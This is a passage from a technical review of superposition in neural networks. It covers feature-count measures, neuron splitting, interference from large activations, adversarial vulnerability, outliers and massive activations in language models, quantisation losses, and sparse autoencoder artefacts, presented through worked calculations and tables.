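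A more basic weakness of the entropy count, F, is that it can understate the number of neurons needed to encode the features without interference, though Bereska and colleagues describe it as that minimum. Avoiding interference takes a separate dimension for every feature, however rare, so a layer with 1,000 features needs 1,000 dimensions even if F is 50. F gives little weight to rare features, which are the ones most likely to share neurons. The researchers advise using F to compare networks under identical autoencoder settings, not as a literal count.

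One such comparison concerns adversarial training, in which a network also learns from inputs altered slightly to make it fail. Elhage and colleagues had suggested that superposition makes networks vulnerable to such inputs, so adversarial training should reduce it. Bereska and colleagues found that the effect depends on the task and the size of the network. F rose to as much as twice its original value in image classifiers that distinguished two classes, but fell by up to 60% in those that distinguished ten. Networks with a single layer of eight neurons lost effective features on every task, while those with 512 neurons gained them even with ten classes.

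The results for small networks and hard tasks look like competition for limited room. The increase in larger networks suggests that they had room to spare, because a layer that can double its effective features after a change in training was probably not full before. However, F can also increase if the same features have more equal shares.

Bereska and colleagues also found that dropout reduced F by up to half. If dropout leads to redundant copies of features, as Marshall and Kirchner proposed, the copies would leave less room for other features. Neurons could then become more polysemantic even though the layer represents fewer features.

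### Splitting neurons at a fixed number of weights

If networks are short of neurons, giving them more should help even without more weights. *Expand Neurons, Not Parameters* tests this on small classifiers. The researchers train an ordinary network, then replace each neuron with two or four new ones. They divide the original neuron's input weights among its replacements, so that each weight goes to only one. The new neurons add output weights, so the researchers remove the smallest weights in the network until the total is the same as before. The split network and the original then train for the same amount of time.

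In one task, the network had to detect whether any of eight clauses was true, where each clause was the AND of four inputs. With eight neurons, it was right 78.7% of the time. Splitting each neuron in two at random raised this to 88.7%, and a split that kept the four inputs of each clause together raised it to 99.4%. A random split often separates a clause's inputs, and would leave about 43% of clauses with no neuron that receives all four.

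The researchers also added up the feature capacities in networks that started with eight neurons. The total cannot exceed eight before splitting.

| Clauses | Before splitting | After splitting by clause | After splitting at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 3.9 | 7.0 | 6.8 |
| 32 | 7.7 | 16.9 | 13.8 |

With 32 clauses, the original network used almost all of its capacity, as one would expect if it was short of neurons. With eight clauses, it used only half, and it wasn't short of neurons, because eight are enough to solve the task. Each neuron could detect one clause perfectly by adding up the clause's four inputs and subtracting 11. True inputs have values between 3 and 3.5 and false ones between 0 and 0.5, so the sum is at least 12 if all four inputs are true and at most 11 otherwise. Training didn't find this solution. Splitting can therefore improve a network by separating features that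 training had mixed unnecessarily, so an improvement alone does not prove that the network was short of neurons.

The experiments on images raise a similar problem. The classifiers had to sort pictures into 100 classes using 512 numbers that CLIP, an existing image model, computed from each picture. As a control, the researchers gave the new neurons the same number of random input weights but let several neurons use the same inputs.

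| Neurons before splitting | Original accuracy | Split, separate inputs | Split, overlapping inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 32.7% | 50.9% | 51.0% |
| 8 | 57.8% | 65.8% | 64.8% |
| 16 | 69.7% | 72.8% | 71.8% |
| 32 | 76.4% | 77.1% | 76.0% |
| 64 | 78.6% | 78.8% | 78.1% |
| 128 | 79.2% | 79.4% | 79.1% |

The gains are largest in the narrowest networks and almost disappear at 64 neurons, as expected if the narrow networks have too few neurons. With four or eight neurons, where the gains are large, the control achieves nearly all of the improvement. This casts doubt on the researchers' conclusion that separating the inputs is essential, which they base on the control generally doing worse. A simpler explanation for the large gains is that a network with four neurons has to compute 100 class scores from only four numbers, and any additional neurons relieve this bottleneck. Separate inputs make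 a clear difference from 32 neurons upwards, where the total gain is less than one percentage point. Splits that kept related inputs together were no better than random ones on these images, perhaps because the researchers' method did not identify the real features.

These results are compatible with the advice of Liu and colleagues, who recommend encouraging superposition to improve small models. Their comparison keeps the width fixed, so a network that avoids overlap has to drop features. Splitting adds neurons, which lets the network keep its features with less overlap.

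Splitting neurons also helps more when the network has more to represent. In the deliberately narrow classifiers of *Expand Neurons, Not Parameters*, a random split with ten neurons raised accuracy by 0.8 percentage points for 40 classes and by 5.9 points for 100 classes. The benefit therefore depends on the number of features per neuron. The gains disappeared at 64 neurons, but this does not show that a language model with thousands of neurons per layer has enough of them, because it may also have far more features.

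## What does a rare large activation do to the other features?

The limit of 44 active features in the earlier example assumes that every active feature has strength 1. A single feature at strength 10 disturbs the other readouts as much as 100 features at strength 1 would. Inputs with unusually many active features cause similar disturbance. The average error can still be low, because both kinds of input are rare.

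### One feature far above its usual strength

Suppose the active features have strengths a₁, a₂ and so on. In a layer with random feature directions of length 1, feature j adds an error with variance aⱼ²/m to the readout of any other feature. The variances of independent errors add up, so the typical noise is √(Q/m), where Q = a₁² + a₂² + …. Q replaces k in the earlier limit, which becomes Q < m/(8 ln d). With 4,096 neurons, 100,000 features and a threshold of one half, Q must stay below about 44. One feature at strength 6.7 is enough to reach this limit, since 6.7² is about 44. If 30 features of strength 1 are already active, one more can have a strength of at most 3.8.

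A single feature at strength 10 produces noise with a standard deviation of 10/√4096 = 0.156, and the threshold is 3.2 times as large. Normally distributed noise exceeds that threshold with a probability of 0.00069, so about 69 of 100,000 readouts give a false alarm. At strength 30, the standard deviation is 0.47 and 14% of the readouts give a false alarm.

| Strength of the large feature | Equivalent number of ordinary features | False alarms if it is active alone | False alarms with 30 ordinary features also active |
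|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9 | almost 0 | 0.02 |
| 5 | 25 | almost 0 | 0.8 |
| 10 | 100 | 69 | 250 |
| 20 | 400 | 5,500 | 6,100 |
| 30 | 900 | 14,000 | 15,000 |

A large activation can also hide other active features. An ordinary active feature's reading falls below one half if its direction has a sufficiently negative inner product with the large feature's direction. When the large activation has strength 30, this happens to about 4 of 30 ordinary active features. The large feature is still easy to read, because the 30 others typically shift its reading of 30 by only 0.09.

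A ReLU limits the error from negative interference to the hidden feature's own value, because the interference can at most reduce the reading to zero. Positive interference has no such limit and grows in proportion to the large activation.

A single large feature always causes false alarms in the same readouts. At strength 10, these are the readouts of the 69 features whose directions have an inner product above 0.05 with its own. When 100 ordinary features are active instead, the false alarms depend on which features they are. Training can correct a recurring error more easily, for example by turning those 69 directions slightly away from the large feature's direction, if the large activation occurs often enough to influence the weights.

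### Too many features at once

If features are rare and independent, the number active on one input follows a Poisson distribution. When the average is 30, more than 44 features are active on about one input in 160, and more than 60 on about one in two million.

Real features tend to occur together, which makes inputs with many active features much more common. Suppose the features come in groups of ten whose members are always on or off together. The average is still 30 active features, or three groups, but five active groups are enough to exceed the limit.

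| Features per group | Standard deviation of k | Inputs with more than 44 active | Average false alarms per input |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (independent) | 5.5 | 0.6% | 0.004 |
| 5 | 12.2 | 15% | 0.1 |
| 10 | 17.3 | 18% | 0.6 |

With groups of ten, the limit is exceeded only slightly more often than with groups of five, but the average number of false alarms is several times higher. The difference comes from the inputs with the most active features. At least 100 features are active on about one input in 900 with groups of ten, and on about one in 190,000 with groups of five.

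These figures assume random directions within each group. In general, the noise on an unrelated readout is the length of the activation vector divided by √m. If ten features are active at strength 1 and at right angles to one another, the squared length is 10. If every pair instead has an inner product of 0.3, the squared length is 10 + 90 × 0.3 = 37. The ten features then add as much noise to an unrelated readout as a single feature at strength √37 ≈ 6.1.

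Training can place correlated features nearly at right angles, as in some toy networks of Elhage and colleagues, or in similar directions, as with related words in the network in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*. Similar directions can help the features in the group, but they also lengthen the activation vector, which adds noise to the readouts of features outside the group.

### Defences and their costs

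The simplest defence is a higher threshold, which a layer implements with a more negative bias. For a threshold θ, the limit is

Q < mθ²/(2 ln d).

Raising θ from 0.5 to 0.8 increases the allowance from 44 to 114, enough for a single feature at strength 10.7, but leaves ordinary features less margin. With 30 ordinary features active, one at strength 1 falls below the threshold about 1% of the time, compared with about three times in a billion at θ = 0.5, and weaker features fall below it more often.

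Shi and colleagues point out that the bias also reduces the values that do pass. With a bias of −0.8, a reading of 1 becomes 0.2. Multiplying the output by 5 restores it to 1 but also multiplies the noise by 5, from 0.09 to 0.43. There is also a limit to how much a bias can help. Even with a threshold of 1, where ordinary features would pass only half the time, the allowance is 178, equivalent to a single feature at strength 13.

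Another option is to cap large values. The function ReLU(f) − ReLU(f − 3) follows f up to 3 and then stays at 3, so a feature at strength 10 adds 9 to Q instead of 100. But strengths of 3, 10 and 30 then all become 3. Using a logarithm, 1 + ln f, for strengths above 1 preserves some of the difference, since 10 becomes 3.3 and 30 becomes 4.4. However, 29 and 30 are then only 0.03 apart, less than the usual noise of 0.09.

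The cap has to act before the feature spreads over the layer, unless the feature lies mostly along one neuron. A feature at strength 10 whose direction covers 4,096 neurons evenly changes each neuron by only 0.16, so capping individual neurons would hardly affect the feature. If later layers only use whether a feature is present, as in Gibson's task of identifying the active inputs, capping removes no information they use.

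Normalising the activation vector to a fixed length replaces false alarms with misses. Suppose the fixed length matches that of an input with 30 ordinary features. Adding a feature at strength 10 roughly doubles the vector's length, so normalisation roughly halves every ordinary reading, to 0.48. The noise stays at its usual 0.09, so there are hardly any false alarms, but with a threshold of 0.5 the readouts miss about 59% of the ordinary features.

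Giving the large feature its own dimension, at right angles to all the other features, prevents interference at any strength. It also doesn't distort any values. Doing this for one feature uses one dimension out of 4,096 and hardly changes the limit of 44, but doing it for 1,000 features leaves 3,096 dimensions for the rest and lowers their limit to 34. Dedicated dimensions are a good solution if only a few features ever become very large.

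Elhage and colleagues found a more targeted defence in their network that computes absolute values. One neuron stores two features with unequal input weights, such as 2 and −½, and output weights of ½ and 2 to compensate. If the first feature is 1, the neuron's activation is 2, which gives a correct output of 1 for the first feature but a false 4 for the second. If the second feature is −1, the false output for the first is only ¼. Another neuron cancels the larger false output. This protects the second output when only the first feature is active, but probably hides the second feature when both are active.

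### Why large values can favour sharing

The quadratic network of Scherlis and colleagues seems to contradict this. In that network, sharing neurons lowers the loss if κ, the normalised fourth moment of the features, is above 3. Occasional large values increase κ, so they favour sharing even though they cause the most interference.

Suppose a feature is 0 with probability 1 − p and otherwise takes a random value z, with positive and negative values equally likely. The average of f² is p times the average of z², and the average of f⁴ is p times the average of z⁴. Dividing the second by the square of the first gives

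κ = (normalised fourth moment of z)/p.

A small p and a heavy-tailed z, meaning one that is occasionally very large, therefore have the same effect. For example, take features that are active half the time. If the active values are always 1 or −1, κ is 2 and each feature should have its own neuron. If one activation in 100 is 10 or −10 instead, the normalised fourth moment of the active values is 25.5 and κ is 51. For two such features of importance 1 and a single neuron, the losses are:

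| Active values | κ | Loss if the neuron carries one feature | Loss if both share it equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| always ±1 | 2 | 1.00 | 1.33 |
| ±1, with one in 100 at ±10 | 51 | 50 | 3.85 |

The penalty for giving a feature the wrong weight grows with κ because this network has to output f². Ignoring a feature at strength 10, for example, leaves an error of about 100. The penalty for interference, meaning the unwanted products f₁f₂, depends instead on the average of f₁²f₂², which is always 1 for independent features with a variance of 1, however heavy the tails.

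Large activations change how the interference loss is distributed across inputs. In the second row of the table, about a quarter of the loss comes from inputs where both features are at ±1, half from inputs where one is at ±10 and the other at ±1, and the last quarter from inputs where both are at ±10. Inputs with at least one large value therefore account for three quarters of the loss, though they make up only 0.5% of the inputs. This is true even though sharing the neuron minimises the average loss.

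This result assumes that the features are independent. If large values of two features tend to occur together, the average of f₁²f₂² can rise from 1 to as much as κ, which makes sharing a neuron much less beneficial.

### What an average error hides

The same issue arises with linear readouts. Shi and colleagues give a formula for the readouts' average squared error that, assuming each feature averages zero, depends only on the features' variances and covariances. Suppose one feature is ±1 on 1% of inputs, and another is ±10 on 0.01% of inputs. Both have a variance of 0.01, so for random directions they cause the same average squared interference. But in the example layer, the first never triggers a false alarm by itself, while the second triggers 69 whenever it is active.

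Crowded inputs are also rare, so they have little weight in the average loss. A trained network can still fail badly on them, because handling them better would hardly lower that loss.

If the loss uses the fourth power of the interference instead, the feature at ±10 has a loss 100 times as large as the one at ±1, although their average squares are equal. This affects which codes do well. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tested hand-designed codes in which each of 100 features used five of 50 neurons. When they assigned the neurons at random, the fourth-power loss was 1.90 times that of the trained network. It fell to 1.36 times when they rearranged the assignments so that features shared fewer neurons, and to 1.12 times when every neuron also served the same number of features.

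### Deliberate interference

So far, the errors from different features have had random signs, so they have partly cancelled. Someone constructing an adversarial example, an input altered to make a network fail, can choose the changes so that their effects on one readout all have the same sign.

Suppose an attacker can change the value of every feature a little, as long as the squares of the changes add up to at most ε². To raise the readout for feature i as much as possible, the attacker changes each other feature in proportion to the inner product of its direction with wᵢ. The readout then rises by

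ε × √(sum of the squared inner products) ≈ ε√(d/m).

For 100,000 features and 4,096 neurons, √(d/m) is 4.9. With ε = 0.1, the attack raises the readout by 0.49, almost the whole threshold, although a typical feature changes by only 0.0003. The 30 ordinary features on a typical input have a total size of √30, or 5.5, so the attack's total size is less than 2% of the input's. A random change of the same size as the attack would typically shift the readout by 0.0016. A single unrelated feature would typically need a strength of about 32 to shift it by 0.49.

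A bias offers little protection here. It suppresses interference only while the total stays below some bound, and an attacker can make many small contributions add up to more than that bound (Gorton and Lewis, 2025, *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*).

In 2022, Elhage and colleagues tested how vulnerable networks were to attacks of up to 10% of the average input size. As superposition formed, the networks became more than three times as vulnerable, and their vulnerability closely followed the number of features per dimension. Standard gradient-based attacks worked poorly on very sparse features because the ReLUs were off 99% of the time and gave no gradient when off. The researchers instead calculated the best attack on each feature from the weights and used the most harmful one.

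Gorton and Lewis attacked networks with 100 features and 20 dimensions using a different method, which adds a little noise before following the gradient. Vulnerability again rose with superposition, but it dipped where the features formed opposite pairs. They suggest that the pattern of overlaps matters as well as the amount. One plausible reason for the dip is that raising one feature in an opposite pair lowers the other's readout, and a ReLU discards the negative result if the other feature is absent.

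### Predicting attacks from feature directions

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, tested whether the feature directions predict the attacks. Their network receives evidence for several classes, compresses it into fewer dimensions and must output the class with the most evidence. Because the input determines the correct answer, they could count as successful only those attacks that changed the network's answer without changing the correct one.

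The most effective attack derived from the weights was similar to attacks found by a standard search. Their cosine similarity was 0.97 for 6 classes in 2 dimensions, 0.96 for 30 classes in 10, and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30. For random directions, it was about 0.

The close match is weaker evidence about superposition than it seems, because the network is linear up to its class scores. Its weights therefore determine the best attack, and a good search should find it, whether or not the class directions overlap. The controls are more informative. With as many dimensions as classes (m = d), the directions were at right angles and none of 1,000 attacks succeeded. When Stevinson and colleagues kept one class at right angles to the others, attacks between the other classes did not change that class's inputs.

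This account also explains why an attack on one network often works on another. Networks trained from different starting weights arranged uncorrelated classes differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred between them. The rate rose to 98% when correlations in the data forced almost the same arrangement on every network.

In image classifiers, Stevinson and colleagues compared each successful attack's effect on the other classes' scores with the effect predicted from the overlaps between class directions. The match was partial and depended on the width of the layer before the class scores. With ten classes, the correlation was 0.89 when that layer had two dimensions but only 0.16 when it had ten. Attacks still succeeded with ten dimensions, so limited room for the classes in that layer can't be the only cause of vulnerability. The researchers claim that superposition is sufficient for adversarial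 examples, not that it is necessary. They also studied mainly class directions, which they could read from the weights, rather than the unknown features of earlier layers.

### Training against attacks

Adversarial training reduced superposition in Elhage and colleagues' toy networks, but eliminated it only when the attacks were 80% as large as the inputs. Gorton and Lewis also found fewer features per dimension after adversarial training, with about half the average interference.

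They had only indirect evidence for a real network, the image classifier ResNet18. Sparse autoencoders reconstructed the activations of adversarially trained versions more accurately, which they take as a sign of less superposition. But activations that vary along fewer dimensions would also be easier to reconstruct, even if the features overlapped just as much. Bereska and colleagues' entropy-based count sometimes rose after adversarial training, so the training does not always reduce superposition.

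In August 2026, Adam Elimadi's *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* proposed that adversarial training makes a network drop the features that attacks can easily disrupt, which leaves fewer to pack into the same space. Elimadi trained toy networks with 20 dimensions on 100 features, multiplying 30 by 6.0 and the other 70 by 0.2. Adversarial training dropped exactly the 70 weak features at all four sparsity levels he tested. Ordinary training kept all 100 at the two sparsest levels, p = 0.12 and p = 0.10.

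The difference in strength probably explains most of this result. The attacks were 10% of the average input size, which the strong features largely determine. At p = 0.10, this makes an attack about 0.9 in size, while a weak feature never exceeds 0.2. An attack could therefore imitate or erase several weak features at once, so their stored values would be unreliable and of little use to the network.

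Elimadi also reports that dropped features overlap more with others than retained ones do. But he rescaled all the directions before comparing them and counted a feature as dropped if its direction was shorter than 0.01, so the overlaps of the dropped features describe directions that the network hardly used. He calls his explanation conceptual and hasn't yet tested it outside toy networks.

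## Do outliers in language models damage stored features?

The large values in the last section belonged to single features. Language models also contain coordinates that are far larger than the rest on nearly every input, and a few tokens have even larger values. These outliers could damage stored features by overlapping with their directions, by shrinking them when a layer normalises its input, or by using up the range of a low-precision number format. Trained models seem to avoid most of the damage from overlap, but low precision causes measurable losses.

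### Outlier dimensions and massive activations

An outlier dimension is a coordinate of the residual stream that is large on nearly every token. Dettmers and colleagues described them in 2022 while developing 8-bit arithmetic for language models. According to *Surgical Repair of Collapsed Attention Heads in ALiBi Transformers* (2026), these dimensions were 20 to 60 times as large as the others and appeared in every layer and at every token position.

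Massive activations are much larger values that occur on only a few tokens. Mingjie Sun and colleagues, who named them in 2024, defined them as values above 100 that are also at least 1,000 times the layer's median, as quoted in *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos, 2026). Smaller models show the same pattern at lower values.

One model can have both kinds of outlier. *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (Qiu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that two dimensions in Qwen3-235B-A22B had values above 1,000 on the first token, and one of them was also unusually large on most other tokens. In Qwen3-Next, which has a different attention design, no value exceeded 38.5, but one dimension still stood out on every token.

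### How massive activations form

In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026), Sun, Canziani and colleagues traced massive activations through several Llama and Qwen models. Each layer of these models has an attention block, which collects information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward block, which contains the neurons. In Llama 2 7B, massive activations appear at the fourth of 64 blocks and disappear at the 62nd.

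1. The first token has no earlier tokens to attend to, so the attention blocks apply the same linear map to it in every text. This turns its vector towards a particular trigger direction.
2. An early feed-forward block multiplies pairs of weighted sums of its input. For some neurons, the two sets of weights are nearly parallel, so the product is close to a square. Unusually large output weights then turn it into a value in the hundreds or thousands.
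3. The residual stream carries this value forward, since later blocks add little to the same coordinates.
4. A late block adds a value of about the same size with the opposite sign, which cancels it.

Whether a token produces massive activations depends more on its position than its meaning. In each of seven models, more than 98% of the vocabulary produced them when placed first. Full stops and line breaks can also produce them later in a text, because these tokens attend mostly to themselves in early layers. *Systematic Outliers in Large Language Models* (2025) also found the outliers on first tokens and on tokens with little meaning. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026) traces massive activations to a single input coordinate, which has to pass a certain value before they appear.

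Which coordinates are affected depends partly on chance. McClendon and colleagues compared three training runs of Pythia-410m and found that no coordinate was among the three largest in more than one run. In the run they followed closely, the final three were already the largest by about step 4,000 of 143,000. In a smaller model, the peak size was roughly proportional to one over the square root of the weight decay, so quadrupling the weight decay would roughly halve it.

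### Attention sinks

Attention weights have to add up to 1, even when no token is relevant. In that case, many attention heads put most of their weight on the first token, which adds little to their output. Researchers call such a token an attention sink. Massive activations make it easy to recognise, because these few large coordinates dominate its normalised vector and make that vector nearly identical in every text.

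But attention sinks can form without massive activations. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained models with 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens and changed how the models normalised activations. The sink ratio in the table measures how common attention sinks are, and lower perplexity means better predictions.

| Normalisation | Largest activation | Sink ratio | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
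| standard, before each block | 3,818 | 46.0% | 10.1 |
| before and after each block | 520 | 44.7% | 9.8 |
| DynamicTanh, a fixed function applied to each coordinate separately | 153 | 61.0% | 10.0 |

The second model predicted text slightly better than the first, even though its largest activation was about a seventh as large. Massive activations therefore don't seem necessary for good predictions.

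### Constant and unpredictable outliers

An outlier could shift a feature's readout by more than the feature itself contributes when it is present. In the earlier layer with 4,096 neurons and 30 ordinary active features, each active feature has a strength of about 12 if we scale the activations so that a typical coordinate has size 1. A feature direction that covers the layer evenly has an entry of about 1/64 at each coordinate, so an outlier of 1,000 in one coordinate shifts the feature's readout by 15.6.

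If the outlier is 1,000 on every token, a bias of −15.6 removes the error. If it varies between 900 and 1,100, the same bias leaves an error of at most 1.6, which is small compared with 12. But if the outlier is 1,000 on some tokens and absent on others, no single bias corrects both cases.

A readout can avoid even an unpredictable outlier by giving that coordinate a weight of zero. It still has 4,095 coordinates to read from, so it loses very little. This is the dedicated-dimension approach from the last section, and it is practical because real outliers occupy only a few fixed coordinates.

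### Damage through normalisation

Ignoring the outlier's coordinate doesn't protect the others from normalisation. Many current language models use RMSNorm, which divides an activation vector by its root mean square and then multiplies each coordinate by a learned number, its gain. With 4,095 coordinates of size 1 and one of 1,000, the root mean square is

√((4,095 + 1,000²)/4,096) ≈ 15.7.

The ordinary coordinates shrink to 0.064 and the outlier becomes 64. An outlier of 3,818, as in the standard model above, would shrink the others about 60-fold. A single outlier 20 or 60 times the usual size shrinks them by a factor of only 1.05 or 1.37, respectively.

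Shrinking doesn't change the ratio of signal to interference, but the next layer's biases stay the same size. A readout that has a threshold of 6 and normally receives 12 from an active feature would receive only about 0.75.

Learned gains can correct this if the outlier is constant. A gain of 15.7 on every ordinary coordinate restores its original size, and a gain near zero removes the outlier. But gains stay fixed after training, so if the outlier varies between 900 and 1,100, the ordinary coordinates range from 11% too large to 9% too small. On a token without the outlier, they are 15.7 times too large.

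The gains therefore can't suit both a token with a massive activation and an ordinary token. Training probably favours ordinary tokens because they are far more common. Features on the few tokens with massive activations then become hard to read in the middle layers. This is probably a small loss for the first token, which has no earlier text to summarise, but a full stop could hold information about the sentence before it. The loss need not be permanent, because each block normalises only its own copy of the residual stream. Once a late block has cancelled the outlier, the ordinary coordinates return to a readable size.

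Outlier dimensions seem to contribute little directly, judging by the gains in trained models. In one model, Qiu and colleagues found that most gains were close to 1, but the gain for the outlier dimension was as low as 0.004, which would reduce the normalised outlier in the example above from 64 to 0.26. They argue that the model uses the outlier mainly to control the size of the other coordinates, but they did not investigate why this control is needed in training. One possible reason is that normalisation also shrinks the gradients that flow back during training. Large gradients can accumulate at the first token because many later tokens attend to it, and McClendon and colleagues confirmed that these gradients fall in proportion to the size of the token's whole vector.

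### Damage through low precision

Quantisation means storing numbers with fewer bits to save memory and time. A simple 8-bit scheme has 255 evenly spaced levels, numbered from −127 to 127, and the gap between levels is the largest absolute value divided by 127. If the largest absolute value is 1,000, the gap is about 7.9, and every value between −3.9 and 3.9 rounds to zero.

We can estimate the effect on features in the layer with 30 active features if we assume that each feature is spread evenly across the layer and that the readouts leave out the outlier's coordinate.

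| Largest value | Step size | Levels from −1 to 1 | False alarms among 100,000 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.02 | 85 | 0.0003 |
| 60 | 0.47 | 5 | 0.0004 |
| 250 | 2.0 | 1 | 0.02 |
| 500 | 3.9 | 1 | 120 |
| 1,000 | 7.9 | 1 | no readable features |

Features that cover many neurons tolerate coarse rounding well because the errors partly cancel. At a step size of 2, most coordinates round to zero, but the remaining ones still identify the active features. By a step size of 7.9, nearly every coordinate rounds to zero and these features are lost, though a feature of strength 12 along a single neuron would survive.

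Engineers avoid much of this damage by using a separate step size for each token, dimension or small group of values. A massive activation then affects only the values that share its step size. Qiu and colleagues saw relatively small changes with an 8-bit format, so they focused on a 4-bit one. They compared three versions of a language model with about 25 billion parameters by their average score on 11 benchmarks.

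| Model | Original score | 4-bit score | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| gated attention | 52.71 | 50.89 | 1.82 |
| gated attention and learned scaling before normalisation | 52.99 | 49.84 | 3.15 |
| gated attention and a learned gate after normalisation | 54.79 | 53.43 | 1.36 |

Gated attention suppresses massive activations in all three models, so the comparison mainly concerns outlier dimensions. The second model had smaller values in its residual stream, but its learned scaling recreated large values inside the normalisation step, and this model lost the most. The third model had smaller activations throughout and lost about half a point less than the first. With SmoothQuant, a method that shifts some of the range from activations to weights, the gap between the first and third models shrank to a quarter of a point. These differences suggest that outlier dimensions cause a modest loss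 at 4 bits, though the models also differ in other ways.

### Limiting or removing outliers

Qiu and colleagues also trained smaller models, with 2 billion parameters, and cut off residual-stream values above a limit. Training failed with a limit of 100 or less, but with a limit of 1,000 it finished with a slightly higher loss, 1.970 instead of 1.964. In a model with gated attention, even a limit of 10 raised the loss only from 1.957 to 1.960. Training therefore seems to depend on massive activations mainly when attention has no other way to reduce its output.

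The results for DynamicTanh conflict. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found almost no change in perplexity when they used it in place of ordinary normalisation. Qiu and colleagues found that the loss rose by 0.259, equivalent to a 30% higher perplexity, and that training worked only at a much lower learning rate. How much suppressing outliers harms performance evidently depends on the rest of the model and its training.

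Removing outliers from an already trained model can do much more harm. Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025), in *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic*, studied outlier dimensions in the last layer, most of which were not outliers in earlier layers. Eight models had between 4 and 38 such dimensions out of several thousand. They set these dimensions to zero and measured how often the model predicted the next token correctly.

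| Model | Outlier dimensions | Original accuracy | Accuracy without them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-14B | 38 | 49.9% | 32.2% |
| Pythia-12B | 36 | 43.0% | 34.3% |
| Llama-8B | 12 | 49.2% | 41.8% |
| Gemma-9B | 6 | 48.4% | 48.0% |

Removing the same number of random dimensions never changed accuracy by more than 0.1 points. In most of the models, the outlier dimensions raise the scores of common tokens such as "the". In Pythia-12B, they contribute about as much to these scores as the other 5,084 dimensions combined. This often helps prediction because common tokens are often correct, but when a rarer token is correct, the other dimensions have to outweigh the outliers' contribution.

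The effect of removing an outlier is harder to interpret in earlier layers because the model normalises the activations afterwards. In the example with one coordinate at 1,000, setting it to zero makes all the others 15.7 times larger after normalisation. This change in scale could make the model fail even if the outlier carried no information. The last-layer experiment avoids this problem because the model multiplies those activations directly by its output weights.

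One milder intervention slightly improved results. In *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) masked some dimensions with large gains before attention, starting at the layer where massive activations form. In a fine-tuned version of Qwen3-4B, scores rose from 53.77 to 54.32 on the general-knowledge test MMLU and from 86.69 to 87.54 on the science test ARC-Challenge. They attribute the improvement to attention that adapts better to the text, but the experiment did not measure whether any stored feature became easier to read.

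### Outliers and dead autoencoder features

Outliers can also prevent sparse autoencoders from finding features. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (Simon, Adams and Zou, 2026) examines dead features, which are autoencoder units that never activate. With identical settings, almost no units were dead for GPT-2, but 72% were dead for AlphaFold3, a protein structure prediction model.

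A dimension with a large average and little variation can leave an autoencoder's units always on or always off. Suppose one dimension is always 1,000 and the others vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1. Before training, the autoencoder's weights are random and its biases are zero. A unit with a weight of 0.01 for the large dimension receives +10 from it on every input and is always on, while a unit with a weight of −0.01 receives −10 and never turns on. Only units with a weight very close to zero for that dimension can turn on or off depending on the other dimensions. Units that never turn on receive no gradient, so training can't correct their weights.

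Simon and colleagues measure the offset by γ, the length of the average activation vector divided by the length of the vector of standard deviations. For 100,000 test inputs, they predict that the share of units whose input is never positive is

Φ(−4.26/γ),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. This gives 0.001% for γ = 1, 20% for γ = 5 and 39% for γ = 15, and it never exceeds 50%. Many more units die if the autoencoder keeps only the 64 most active of its 8,192 units, because the same units win on every input. A second version of the formula then predicts 98% for γ = 15. AlphaFold3 has a γ of about 15, and 98% of its autoencoder's units were dead before training.

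Training revives some dead units, but those whose inputs are always negative stay dead until the autoencoder's bias matches the average activation. In artificial data with γ of 30 or more, 75% to 90% of units were still dead after two million training steps.

The proposed remedy is to set the autoencoder's initial bias to the centre of the activations, so that the average is subtracted from the start. This reduced the initial share of dead units from 98% to under 5% for AlphaFold3, and from 83% to almost zero for the protein model ESM3. For ESM3, a centred autoencoder with 2,048 units matched 100 of 187 known biological concepts, compared with 61 for an uncentred one of the same size and 73 for an uncentred one with 8,192 units. The main exception was the genome model Evo1, where 73% of units were still dead at the start because four directions held 99% of the variance.

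These results show harm to the autoencoders used to detect features, not to the network's own features. Subtracting a constant from the protein models' activations revealed more of their features without changing the models themselves. Simon and colleagues also trained autoencoders without dead units for every language model they tested.

### Misleading autoencoder scores

Massive activations cause a different measurement problem, which does affect language models. If one token in 100 has a value of 1,000 in one coordinate, and the other 4,095 coordinates each have a variance of 1, the large coordinate accounts for 71% of the total variance. An autoencoder can therefore score well on variance explained while reconstructing little else.

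In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) found that a single direction held between 70% and 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers of ten language models. Their autoencoders for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside that direction unexplained. That direction's share of the variance depends heavily on which tokens researchers include. In Llama-3.1-8B, leaving out the first token lowered it from 97% to 3%. *Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models* (2026) reports a much smaller share, about 9% on average, for the largest single dimension in its models. The two results need not conflict, because a direction can combine several dimensions and the samples of tokens also differed.

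The dominant direction also distorts lists of important features. Delisle and Tan ranked GPT-2's autoencoder features by how much removing each one worsened the model's predictions. On average, 47 of the top 50 had no match in an autoencoder trained from a different random start, compared with about 27 of 50 randomly chosen features. Each autoencoder had used a different combination of units to reconstruct the same large direction.

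When Delisle and Tan removed this direction before training and added it back afterwards, the share of the top 50 that recurred in the affected models rose from between 4% and 39.5% to between 73% and 99.5%. High explained variance is therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder has found most of a layer's features.

### Useful machinery or interference

At full precision, most of the evidence suggests that outliers are useful and interfere little with other features. They occupy few coordinates, and the learned gains can make their direct contribution small. Massive activations also affect few tokens and hardly vary with the text. Clipping or deleting outliers harms the model, which is consistent with their being useful, although part of the harm may come from the change in scale.

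Models with smaller outliers score better, but this may not be because outliers damage features. The gate that Qiu and colleagues added after normalisation can also adjust each coordinate separately, which may help regardless of outliers. They also tested a simpler gate that multiplies all of a token's coordinates by the same number. It reduced the outlier dimensions about as much, but the model performed about as well as one with no gate, which suggests that smaller outliers alone didn't improve the model.

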